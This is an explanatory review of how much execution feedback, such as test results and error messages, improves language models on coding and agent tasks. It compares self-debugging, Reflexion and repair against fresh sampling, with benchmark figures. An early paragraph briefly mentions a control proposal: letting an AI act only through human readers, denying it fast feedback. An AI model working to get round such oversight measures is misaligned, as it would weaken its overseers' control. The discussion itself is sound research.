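# How much AI systems gain from execution feedback in coding and agent tasks

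## What execution feedback is and how its benefit is measured

Execution feedback is the information that comes back when a computer runs a program written by a language model or carries out an action the model chose. It may be an error message, a test result, the program's output, or the new state of a file or web page. A model can write a complete solution to a programming problem without this feedback, but most coding tools now run the program, return the result to the model and let it revise, often several times. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records of coding agents at work.

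The measured effect of execution feedback ranges from a small loss to gains of tens of percentage points. Part of that spread comes from differences in models and tasks, and much of the rest comes from what each experiment uses as its point of comparison. The size of the effect also matters for AI safety. One proposal is to let an AI act only through human readers, so that it never quickly sees the consequences of its outputs. How much performance this restriction sacrifices depends on how much fast feedback helps.

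### The loop

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers, and the model produces this:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the middle element. That works for lists of odd length. For lists of even length the median is the mean of the two middle elements, and the function gets it wrong. A unit test, a small piece of code that calls the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct value, can expose this. A test on [3, 1, 2] passes. A test on [4, 1, 3, 2] fails, with a message such as:

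```
FAILED: median([4, 1, 3, 2])
expected 2.5, got 3
```

The surrounding software puts the task, the failed function and the message into a new prompt, and the model writes a second version:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    m = len(xs) // 2
    if len(xs) % 2 == 1:
        return xs[m]
    return (xs[m - 1] + xs[m]) / 2
```

Both tests now pass and the loop stops. Researchers call this kind of retry self-repair, and self-debugging is its best-known version. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) adds a step before the repair, in which a model turns the terse error message into a short explanation of what went wrong.

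Messages vary widely in how much they reveal about a fault. A compiler reports faults that are visible before the program runs on any input, such as a missing bracket or a type mismatch. It would not have flagged the first median function, and *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly classifies compiler messages as unable to locate logical errors. A crash produces a traceback, the list of calls that led to it, which usually includes the faulty line. When a program runs without crashing but fails a test, the message shows only a symptom, such as an output of 3 instead of 2.5, and does not locate the cause.

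In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) ran the plain loop with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, very small by current standards. The retries fixed many undefined names and syntax errors, but rarely fixed programs that ran and returned the wrong answer.

At minimum, a test returns a verdict of pass or fail. Anything more is diagnostic content, such as the failing input, the expected value or the line of the error. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes binary signals from detailed results. The *FeedbackEval* benchmark (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes both extremes, with full test reports and a fixed message stating only that the code is wrong and needs fixing.

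### Agents and scores

An agent is a language model that acts in steps. In the notation of *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the agent at step t receives an observation o_t from its environment and chooses an action a_t based on its context, the whole history (o_1, a_1, …, a_(t−1), o_t). A coding agent's actions are mostly reading and searching files, editing them, and running commands. The program around the model that lets it act is called a scaffold or harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes in the harness the tools, the sandbox where code runs, the memory, the permissions, and the channels that carry feedback to the model.

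Experiments on short programs usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. For each problem, generate n programs (they used 200), count the number c that pass, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n are all wrong. With ten programs of which three pass, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The average over all problems is the score.

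The usual score for work on whole codebases is the resolve rate, the share of tasks in which the model's patch resolves the issue. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. In each task, the model receives an issue (a bug report or feature request) and a copy of the code, and has to produce a patch, which is a file of edits. The benchmark applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. At least one of these tests fails on the old code and passes with the reference solution, and a median of 51 more check that existing features still work. A patch resolves the issue only if all of the tests pass.

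Studies differ in whether the tests that provide feedback also grade the final program, a difference that is easy to miss when comparing results. In the experiments of Olausson and colleagues, the feedback loop uses the full test suite, so a program that passes in the loop has by definition succeeded. A deployed agent has no such tests and usually has to write its own. If its function doesn't account for lists of even length, its tests may well omit them too. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) treats a pass on this kind of test as a reason to stop and submit, and uses the hidden evaluator to determine correctness.

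The hidden tests can pass wrong patches and fail correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset, and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. It also describes an OpenAI audit of 138 of those tasks, which found tests tied to one particular implementation and requirements that were not in the issue. Most of these faults affect both versions of an agent graded on the same tasks, so the difference between their scores is probably more reliable than either score alone, though a gap of a point or two still deserves little weight.

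### What a retry can supply

When the median function comes back corrected, the test message is the obvious explanation. It is only one of several.

The model got another attempt, and because sampling is random, a second draw from the original prompt might have handled even-length lists without any hint. The system also got a verdict, which it used to discard the first program and keep the second. The model saw its failed attempt, which could help by giving it something nearly right to edit, or hurt by tying it to a bad approach. It also received the diagnostic content: the list [4, 1, 3, 2], the correct answer of 2.5 and the program's answer of 3. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, objects that earlier studies often combined the failing code, the evidence from running it and the instruction to retry, making it impossible to tell which had produced the gain.

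The verdict is the component that people most often overlook, because it can help even if the model never receives it. McAndrews shows its value directly by comparing a repair loop with and without early stopping, using the same model and repair instructions. With early stopping, the loop returned a program as soon as it passed. Without it, the loop kept revising programs that were already correct and often broke them, and each extra round of revision did more harm than good.

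Besides feedback on their errors, agents can gain information about the task itself. In the question-answering experiments of Yao and colleagues, one action searches for a Wikipedia entry and returns its first five sentences. Those sentences are part of what the agent needs to answer the question, and drawing more answers from the original prompt would not supply them. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) similarly argues that a longer chain of thought before the response brings in no new information from the environment, whereas another step of interaction can. This information matters a great deal on repository tasks. The codebases in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines and the reference patches edit about 33, so most of an agent's early observations help it find the code to change.

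### Five attempts and a test

The first two components can raise the success rate substantially by themselves. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, independently on every attempt. It makes five attempts from the same prompt, and the system runs each against a perfect test and keeps the first that passes. The system fails only if all five attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or 96.9%, even though the model never sees an error message or a failed program. If the system instead picks one of the five at random, it succeeds 50% of the time, the same as with one attempt. The extra attempts therefore help only if the system has some way to tell which ones are correct.

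The gain from retries depends on how difficulty is spread across the tasks, so the one-shot score alone is not enough to predict it. If half the tasks have a 90% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 10% chance, the one-shot rate is again 50%. Five checked attempts solve nearly all the easy tasks (1 − 0.1^5) but only 41.0% of the hard ones (1 − 0.9^5), for an average of 70.5%.

Real tests also let some wrong programs through. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for this. If p is the chance that an attempt is right, f the chance that the test passes a wrong program, and the test passes every right one, then an attempt passes with probability s = p + f(1 − p), and N attempts yield a correct answer with probability

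(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Success cannot exceed p/s, however large N becomes. With f at 10%, the limit is 90.9% for a task with a 50% chance of success per attempt and 52.6% for a task with a 10% chance. A test that accepts some wrong attempts lowers the limit most on hard tasks, because most attempts at them are wrong.

| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | Five, one picked at random | Five, perfect test | Five, test passes 10% of wrong programs |
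|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 50% | 96.9% | 89.2% |
| 90% on half the tasks, 10% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 70.5% | 66.6% |

Measured success rates look more like the lower row. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Chen and colleagues illustrate the same unevenness in code with three problems that their model had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing.

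Their results also put a number on the verdict. One version of their model solved 37.7% of problems with a single program. Given 100 programs per problem, picking the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability raised this to 44.5%, and picking one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%. The programs came from the same model in both cases, so the 33 points between the last two figures are the advantage of running the tests over relying on the model's own confidence. (These are oracle tests, so the figure is an upper bound on what selection could achieve.)

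The advantage mostly disappears when there is no test to run. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per MATH problem from the same Llama model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When majority voting or a learned scoring model had to choose the answer, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. More samples make a correct answer more likely to appear but no easier to recognise, as *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) states in a formal setting. A poor test also limits how many samples are worth drawing. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that when wrong programs that pass the test carry a penalty, the best number of samples is finite and often low, even if sampling itself carries none.

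In blind resampling, the model retries from the original prompt without seeing its failed attempt. The name is a little misleading, because the system around the model still runs every program and uses the result to decide when to stop. If self-repair does no better than blind resampling, this suggests that the model gained little from seeing its failed program and the error message. It does not suggest that running the code was unnecessary, since both methods ran it.

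### Six designs and their baselines

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether execution feedback helps. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model retrying with execution feedback scored 12.2 points higher than it did in one shot, but 6.1 points lower than it did with blind resampling and the same number of attempts.

Experiments on agents are harder to interpret because an agent usually differs from a one-shot system in more than its access to feedback. Lin and colleagues criticize comparisons with Agentless for this reason, since Agentless is a fixed repair pipeline that drops both the many-step loop and the repeated execution. Their own experiment keeps the scaffold and removes only the ability to run project code. An agent "without execution" in such a study still gets feedback from the environment, because it can list,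 search and read files, which gives it many of the observations that reveal the task.

The main designs, with the baseline for each, are these:

| Design | Baseline | What the feedback condition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-debugging against a single answer (McAndrews) | One-shot answer | More attempts, the verdict, sight of the failed program and diagnostic content, all together |
| Repair at equal cost (Olausson and colleagues) | The same number of fresh samples, checked by the same tests | Sight of the failed program and diagnostic content |
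| Placebo messages (Verma; İşcan) | A retry with the failed program and an uninformative message | Diagnostic content |
| Agents against one-shot systems (Yao and colleagues) | A model that answers without acting | Observations of the task, usually along with other changes to the system |
| Execution switched off (Lin and colleagues) | The same agent, unable to run project code | Verdicts and diagnostic content from running code |
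| Varied test quality (Tao and colleagues) | The same agent with no test supplied | Further revisions, guided by verdicts and messages of differing accuracy |

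## Self-debugging on short programs, compared with a single answer

The most direct way to measure the effect of execution feedback is to score a model's first program, let the model revise it after a test run, and score the final program. Chen, Lin and colleagues named this method self-debugging in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (April 2023). They also tested how the gain changes when the code isn't run, which makes their paper more informative than many later ones.

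### Self-Debugging

Self-debugging needs no extra training. The prompt includes a few worked examples of debugging, and the model then works in turns of up to three steps. In the generation step, it writes a program. In the explanation step, it describes that program in words, usually line by line, which programmers call rubber duck debugging. In the feedback step, a message about whether the program is correct is added to the prompt for the next turn. The message can come from running tests or from the model's own judgement. The loop ends when the feedback is that the program is correct, or after ten turns. Most successful runs ended within three turns.

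In one example, a C++ function reads a digit from a string with `num[i] - '0'`, which subtracts one character code from another to get the digit's value. The model copied the expression into Python, where strings cannot be subtracted, and the program crashed. The feedback message included the failed test, the line and the type error, and the model's next version correctly used `ord(num[i]) - ord('0')`. When the feedback was only that the translation was wrong, the model did not find the fix.

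The three tasks differ in how many tests the model can use. On Spider, the model writes a SQL query to answer a question and has no tests. The system runs the query and shows the model up to two rows of the result, and the model must judge for itself whether the query is right. On TransCoder, the model translates 560 C++ functions into Python. The problem description includes all ten tests for each function, and the loop continues until the program passes them. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, each of the 500 problems has three tests. The model sees one, and the other two stay hidden until the final grading.

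The table gives the accuracy of three OpenAI models on the two tasks with tests. Codex was specialised for code. Both self-debugging columns show the best result among several message formats, so they slightly overstate the accuracy of self-debugging.

| Task and model | First program | Self-debugging, no execution | Self-debugging with execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
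| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 69.2% | 74.2% |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4% | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3% | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| TransCoder, GPT-3.5 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4% | 83.9% | 92.5% |

Self-debugging raised GPT-4's score on MBPP by 7.8 points, including 3.6 points from prompting the model to review its program without running it. On TransCoder, GPT-4 gained 13.1 points, 1.1 of them without execution. Execution therefore added about 4 points on MBPP and 12 on TransCoder. Without test results, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident in their first programs. Codex's MBPP score fell from 61.4% to 57.6% when it debugged in the simplest format, with no explanation and no execution.

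Turning off execution removes both the verdict on whether the program was right and the details of any failed test. One message format partly separates the two, because the system ran the tests but gave the model only the verdict. With that format, GPT-4 reached 80.9% on TransCoder. Adding the details of a failed test raised this to 88.8%, so most of its gain depended on the details. On the same task, Codex got most of its gain from the verdict, reaching 89.3% with the verdict alone and 91.6% with the details. On MBPP, the verdict alone took GPT-4 to 78.8%, most of the way to its best score. It is hard to draw a general rule from these results.

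On Spider, where no test could show whether an answer was correct, the gains from self-debugging were small. Codex's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.1%, and only with the explanation step, although it gained 9 points on the hardest questions. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73.2% to 73.6%.

Most of the successful repairs were small. On TransCoder, 61.9% of GPT-3.5's fixes corrected a wrong output and the rest corrected a crash. On MBPP, 69.2% of GPT-4's fixes corrected a wrong output. In these cases the first program was usually very close to a correct one. Over 30% of the successful TransCoder fixes dealt with differences between C++ and Python, like the one in the example. On Spider, the most common fixes corrected wrong filter conditions (25.7%) and added a missing keyword that removes duplicate rows (17.1%).

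### When the feedback tests also do the grading

The larger TransCoder gain comes from a loop that had access to the grading tests, which can inflate the result. The loop stops when a program passes those tests, so it never breaks a correct program and the score can only go up. A failing program only has to be fixed for the ten inputs the model sees, and it may still be wrong on others.

A model can also learn what the task is from the tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced MBPP, describes a problem that asks for a function to count the most common words in a dictionary. Its tests require only the four most common words, in descending order, a requirement no reader could guess from the request. A model that fails such a test and then sees the expected output has learned part of the specification, so its improvement is little evidence of debugging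 skill. This effect is probably small in the Self-Debugging results. On TransCoder, the C++ source already defines the correct behaviour, and on MBPP, the same test appears in the prompt from the start.

MBPP is the more realistic of the two measurements because two of its three tests stay hidden, though the model still has access to the third, which is also used to grade it.

### Reflexion and self-written tests

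In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) objected that Self-Debugging's use of ground-truth tests "invalidate[s] pass@1 eligibility". Their system has the model write a varied set of tests from the problem description, discards any that are not valid code, and uses up to six. When the program fails a test, the model writes a short reflection in plain language on what went wrong and what to do differently. The system stores the reflection in memory and includes it in the prompt for the next attempt.

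Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from 80.1% to 91.0%. On 40 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, the score rose from 7.5% to 15.0%, or from three problems to six. On MBPP in Python, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

Shinn and colleagues traced the loss to the tests the model wrote for itself. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong. On MBPP, 16.3% were wrong, and the loop submitted them as finished. Failing the tests was also an unreliable sign of error, since 59% of the MBPP programs that failed were correct.

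The Reflexion paper also tested the system with parts removed, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust. The plain model solved 60%, and full Reflexion solved 68%. With tests but no written reflection, the score stayed at 60%. With reflection but no tests, it dropped to 52% because the model kept editing programs that were already right. Each 8-point difference is only four programs, so the ordering is suggestive at best. A weaker open model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion.

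It is unclear how much the 91% depends on self-written tests. According to *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025), Reflexion checks the code against the hidden oracle tests before attempting a repair, which would protect correct programs from needless edits. The MBPP loss is hard to reconcile with this, because a loop that never edits a correct program cannot score lower than it started, unless the baseline came from a different set of first programs.

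Their own experiment runs the same loop with the benchmark's tests and with tests the model writes itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 94.5% on HumanEval. After two rounds it scored 97.6% with detailed feedback from the benchmark's tests and 87.2% with feedback from ten tests of its own. GPT-4o started at 92.1% and scored 95.1% with the benchmark's tests and 91.5% with its own. About 89% of the expected outputs in Claude's tests were right, but a single wrong one can make a correct program fail, and only 57% of its test suites had no wrong outputs. Self-written tests did better on harder problems, where a failed test more often means a real bug. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, GPT-4o gained 3.1 points when the feedback contained only whether the program passed.

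### Seven models, round by round

The models in those 2023 papers are long out of date. In April 2026, Arimbur repeated the basic experiment with seven models from 2024 and 2025 in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*. Each model made a first attempt and then up to four repairs, receiving its last program and the error message for each repair. The benchmarks were HumanEval and a cleaned-up set of 257 MBPP problems. As on TransCoder, the same tests provided both the feedback and the grades.

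| Model | HumanEval: first program | After one repair | After four | MBPP: first program | After one repair | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 76.8% | 55.6% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 86.4% | 90.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 65.4% | 77.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 91.5% | 93.9% | 72.0% | 85.6% | 92.6% |
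| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 81.7% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 86.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 82.9% | 90.2% | 66.5% | 85.2% | 92.2% |

Every model improved on both benchmarks, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The first repair accounted for at least half of every gain, and the first two together for at least three quarters.

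Newer models also make most of their gains in the first one or two repair attempts. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that 53% of the total gain came from the first repair. In 38% to 49% of the cases that were never fixed, the model repeated the same wrong program for ten attempts. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave buggy Python programs and failing tests to five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the programs that the models fixed took one or two of the five possible passes.

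A gain in percentage points can be a poor measure of how well a model repairs code. In Arimbur's HumanEval results, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gained 9.8 points, or 16 problems, but Llama fixed 30% of its 54 initial failures while Gemini fixed 73% of its 22.

Some of the gains also come from fixing formatting problems in the first answer rather than programming errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest HumanEval gain partly because its reasoning text sometimes got mixed into its code, which made the first program fail. The same problem affected Qwen3 32B when its reasoning mode was on. With reasoning off, its score rose from 87.8% to 92.7% after repair. With reasoning on, stray text cut its first score to 75.0% and repair raised it to 89.0%, so the gain was nearly three times as large but the final score was lower.

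The larger gains on MBPP may have a similar explanation. The first prompt contained no tests, and a Python error message from a failed test usually prints the line with the expected value. For some problems, the model therefore probably first saw what was required when it made its first repair, although the cleaned-up set should contain fewer vague problems than the original. Arimbur points instead to the lower starting scores and to the short problems, which make errors easier to diagnose.

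Repair rates varied widely by type of error. On HumanEval, models repaired about 77% of undefined names, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but returns a wrong answer. This is compatible with the Self-Debugging result that most successful fixes corrected wrong outputs, because wrong outputs are the most common failure and can make up most of the fixes even at a low repair rate. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, ran a repair loop with four Qwen2.5 models and found that assertion failures made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, a harder set of Python tasks, and all of them on HumanEval. They attribute this to the message for a wrong value, which, unlike a crash report, gives only the line of the test, wherever the fault lies.

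### Repair and resampling on HumanEval

Arimbur also compared repair with five independent samples per problem, for four of the models.

| Model | Repair, up to five attempts | Five fresh samples | Tokens, repair | Tokens, fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
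| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Repair matched or beat resampling for three of four models and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill usage). Arimbur concludes that error messages become more useful than fresh samples as models get stronger.

Arimbur acknowledges that temperature confounds the comparison. This setting, which controls how random a model's output is, was 0 for repair and 0.8 for resampling. Resampling needs some randomness, because at temperature 0 a model given the same prompt will write nearly the same program five times. But a high temperature tends to make any single program a little less reliable, which favours repair on the first attempt, while a low one makes a model more likely to repeat itself, which may hurt repair on later attempts. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the value of the error message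 without a third arm that runs repair at temperature 0.8.

The differences are also small. Llama 3.3 70B's lead of 2.4 points amounts to four problems, and its first-attempt score varied between 81.1% and 84.1% in Arimbur's other runs, even at temperature 0.

The token saving looks weaker still, because it seems to come mostly from the stopping rule. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling drew all five samples for every problem, even if the first one passed. Llama 3.3 70B's 820 fresh samples averaged about 282 tokens each. If resampling had also stopped at the first pass, and its first samples had failed on 28 problems, as the first programs in the repair arm did, it would have needed at most 164 + 4 × 28 = 276 samples. That is about 78,000 tokens, compared with the 112,000 that repair used. By the same rough calculation, resampling would also have used fewer tokens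 than repair for the other three models. The calculation assumes that unsolved problems use no more tokens per sample than average, which may be optimistic.

### What the single answer leaves open

If self-debugging scores higher than a single answer, that shows that a system with retries and tests does better than one with neither. This may be enough for someone deciding whether to add a repair loop to a product. It does not show that the error messages helped the model, because the loop also had more attempts and a test to choose between them.

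Choosing problems that models tend to fail makes it harder to isolate the gain from feedback. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) used the 32 LeetCode problems that four models had failed most often and allowed up to ten rounds of repair. In a calibration run, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 68.8% within ten rounds, and reasoning models gained more than the others overall. But problems selected this way include some that the models failed by chance, and ten new attempts would solve some of those without feedback. For three of the models, temperature also rose from 0.1 in the single attempts to 0.9 in the loop.

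Direct evidence shows that luck matters. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a failed program was 36 times more likely to be repaired if another first attempt at the same task had passed. Repair thus worked mainly on tasks that the model could solve anyway. Adnan and Kuhn took the 40 HumanEval cases that their repair loop had failed to solve in six attempts and gave the same models six fresh tries at each, without feedback. The fresh tries solved 20 of them. This test favours fresh sampling because it includes only cases where repair had failed, but it shows that a loop can get stuck on a bad first program.

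On TransCoder, Codex did better by self-debugging a single program than by drawing five fresh samples, and nearly as well as by drawing ten. However, Chen, Lin and colleagues compared the methods by number of programs, and a repair prompt uses far more tokens than a fresh one because it includes the failed code, the test results and an explanation.

The choice of baseline may also explain why studies appear to disagree about weak models. Arimbur presents the gains of Llama 3.1 8B as an update to Olausson and colleagues, who had found little benefit from self-repair in weaker models. But Olausson and colleagues found that gains were often modest and sometimes absent after accounting for the compute that repair uses. With self-repair, Arimbur's small model scored 9.8 points higher than its own first answers but 3.1 points lower than five fresh samples.

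## Repair compared with fresh samples at equal cost

The compute used for a repair loop could instead generate several fresh programs, each run against the same tests. Olausson and colleagues therefore argued in 2023 that a repair loop should get credit only for the additional problems it solves compared with the same number of fresh samples.

Repair can be more useful than a fresh sample even if it succeeds less often than a first attempt. In the earlier example, the model has a 90% chance of success on the easy half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the hard half. Its first program succeeds 50% of the time, but 90% of the failures are on hard tasks. A second fresh program solves only 18% of the tasks where the first one failed (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%), so repair is the better use of the next call if it fixes more than 18% of the failed programs.

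### The repair tree

Olausson and colleagues start by sampling n_p first programs from the task description. If one of them passes all the tests, the search ends. Otherwise, the model writes n_f explanations of what is wrong with each program and n_r repairs for each explanation. Drawn as a diagram, this is a tree with the task at the root, and the number of programs in it is

n_p + n_p × n_f × n_r.

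When the same model explains the failure and repairs the program, it does both in one response. With n_fr such responses per failed program, the sample count becomes n_p + n_p × n_fr. The baseline is the same model's pass@k, with k set to this count.

They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama 13B on HumanEval and on 300 problems (60 introductory, 180 interview and 60 competition) from APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems. They ran both methods at a temperature of 0.8, which avoids the confound in Arimbur's later comparison. To save money, they generated one large tree per task and drew 1,000 smaller trees from it for each setting.

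GPT-4's results on APPS depended on how it divided the budget:

| First programs | Repairs of each | Total programs | Pass rate relative to fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 22 | 0.97 |

These are ratios, so if fresh samples solved 60% of the problems, 1.05 would mean 63%. GPT-4's best setting on APPS was 8% better than fresh sampling. On HumanEval, the best settings gained up to 10% for Code Llama and 3% for GPT-3.5, which was already near the maximum. GPT-3.5 gained only marginally on APPS, and only with many first programs. All these figures come from the best of many settings, so they slightly overstate the gain from repair.

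Ten first programs are likely to include several approaches to the problem, and one program may need only a small fix. If there are only two, both may use the wrong algorithm, and ten repairs of each will mostly keep it. Half the programs in the more successful tree are also fresh samples. GPT-4 therefore did better with a mixture of fresh samples and repairs than with fresh samples alone or almost all repairs.

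Task difficulty is a poor predictor of whether repair will beat fresh sampling. GPT-4's repairs passed 28.8% of the time on introductory problems and under 9% on the two harder levels, but fresh programs also fail more often on hard problems. GPT-3.5's gain from repair over fresh samples reached 34% on competition problems, while Code Llama's gain shrank as problems got harder.

### Explanations from stronger models and from people

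Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were poor at explaining their own mistakes, so they had a stronger model write the explanations and the weaker one write the repairs. On HumanEval, 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs passed with its own explanations, 20.1% with GPT-3.5's and 39.3% with GPT-4's. On APPS, GPT-4's explanations raised the success rate of GPT-3.5's repairs from 4.7% to 11.5%. With this help, repair did better than fresh samples from the same weaker model at every budget tested.

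The main comparison counts programs but not GPT-4's explanations, even though GPT-4's output costs more than the weaker model's. A good explanation can also include the idea for a solution, in which case GPT-4 has done part of the programming.

The last experiment used human explanations. The researchers took 40 failed GPT-4 programs from 20 APPS tasks, 14 of which were introductory. Sixteen participants, nearly all graduate students, each explained the faults in five programs, so every program got two human explanations. GPT-4 also wrote two explanations for each program, then 25 repairs based on each of the four explanations.

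| Problem level | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanations | Repairs that passed, human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The competition row is based on only six programs, but people did better than GPT-4 at every level. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. The outcome could depend on which explanation was used. For one introductory program, all 25 repairs based on one of GPT-4's explanations passed, while none based on the other did.

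The participants had considerable help, since they saw the error message and two GPT-4 explanations and could run the code. The study did not record how long they took, and it compared their explanations with GPT-4's, not with fresh samples. Each participant received $15 for five explanations, and the $3 paid for each one would have bought many more GPT-4 programs. The experiment is good evidence that poor diagnosis limited GPT-4's repairs, but it does not show that human-guided repair was better than fresh samples at the same cost.

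### Contest problems with hidden tests

In the repair-tree experiments, the same tests guided and graded the repairs. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) used CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems. The model saw results from each problem's public tests, but the final grade also depended on private tests it did not see.

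Their measure is pass n@k. The model writes k programs, the system submits the n that do best on the public tests, and the problem counts as solved if any of those n is correct. Pass 1@3 therefore compares a chain of up to three attempts with the best of three fresh programs. The table gives the results at temperature 0.2, with and without prompts that ask the model to reason about the problem.

| Model | Three fresh programs | Up to three turns | Fresh programs, reasoning prompts | Up to three turns, reasoning prompts |
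|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 23.1% | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3% | 29.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.9% | 35.4% | 31.8% | 40.1% |

Without the reasoning prompts, repair scored 4.5 points lower than fresh sampling for GPT-4o and a little over 2 points higher for the two Llama models. With the prompts, repair scored higher for all three. The low temperature probably favours repair, because it makes fresh programs resemble each other. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama 3.1 70B scored 24.1% with either method when the reasoning prompts were off. The comparison also doesn't account for the extra text that the reasoning prompts produce.

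With 100 programs and 10 submissions allowed per problem, Llama 3.1 70B did best when repair chains had at most three turns. Ordinary pass@10 kept rising as the chains got longer because it doesn't account for the extra programs generated. More detailed feedback made each program more similar to the one before, and simple messages worked best for most models.

Training can change which method works better. *RLEF* (2024) used reinforcement learning to teach models to use execution feedback. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model did best with independent samples at most budgets. After training, repair consistently did better, and chains of up to five turns did best. Newer coding models have probably had more training of this kind, so the 2023 figures may not apply directly to them.

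### Reasoning models and agents

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that fresh sampling was consistently better than repair for the same number of programs, even for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The paper tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 on 167 LiveCodeBench problems. With fresh sampling, the system chose the program that passed the most tests, some public and some written by Gemini. With repair, the model saw its previous program and the errors from the public tests.

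Part of the gap arose because retries sometimes broke a correct program. Choosing the best program from the chain recovered some of these losses, but fresh samples stayed ahead. Longer prompts did not explain the gap, since Gemini's single-program accuracy was 62.2% normally and 63.2% after 32,000 tokens of unrelated code. The rest came from a lack of variety. Retries resembled each other more than fresh programs did, and the models reasoned much less before writing them. Retries therefore used fewer tokens, so a comparison at equal tokens would have been more favorable to repair.

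In Gu and colleagues' experiments, repair matched fresh sampling only when the models also saw errors from the private tests, and then only for Gemini and the 14-billion-parameter model, not the 7-billion one. With public tests alone, a repair chain gets no more errors to fix once its program passes them, even if the program is wrong.

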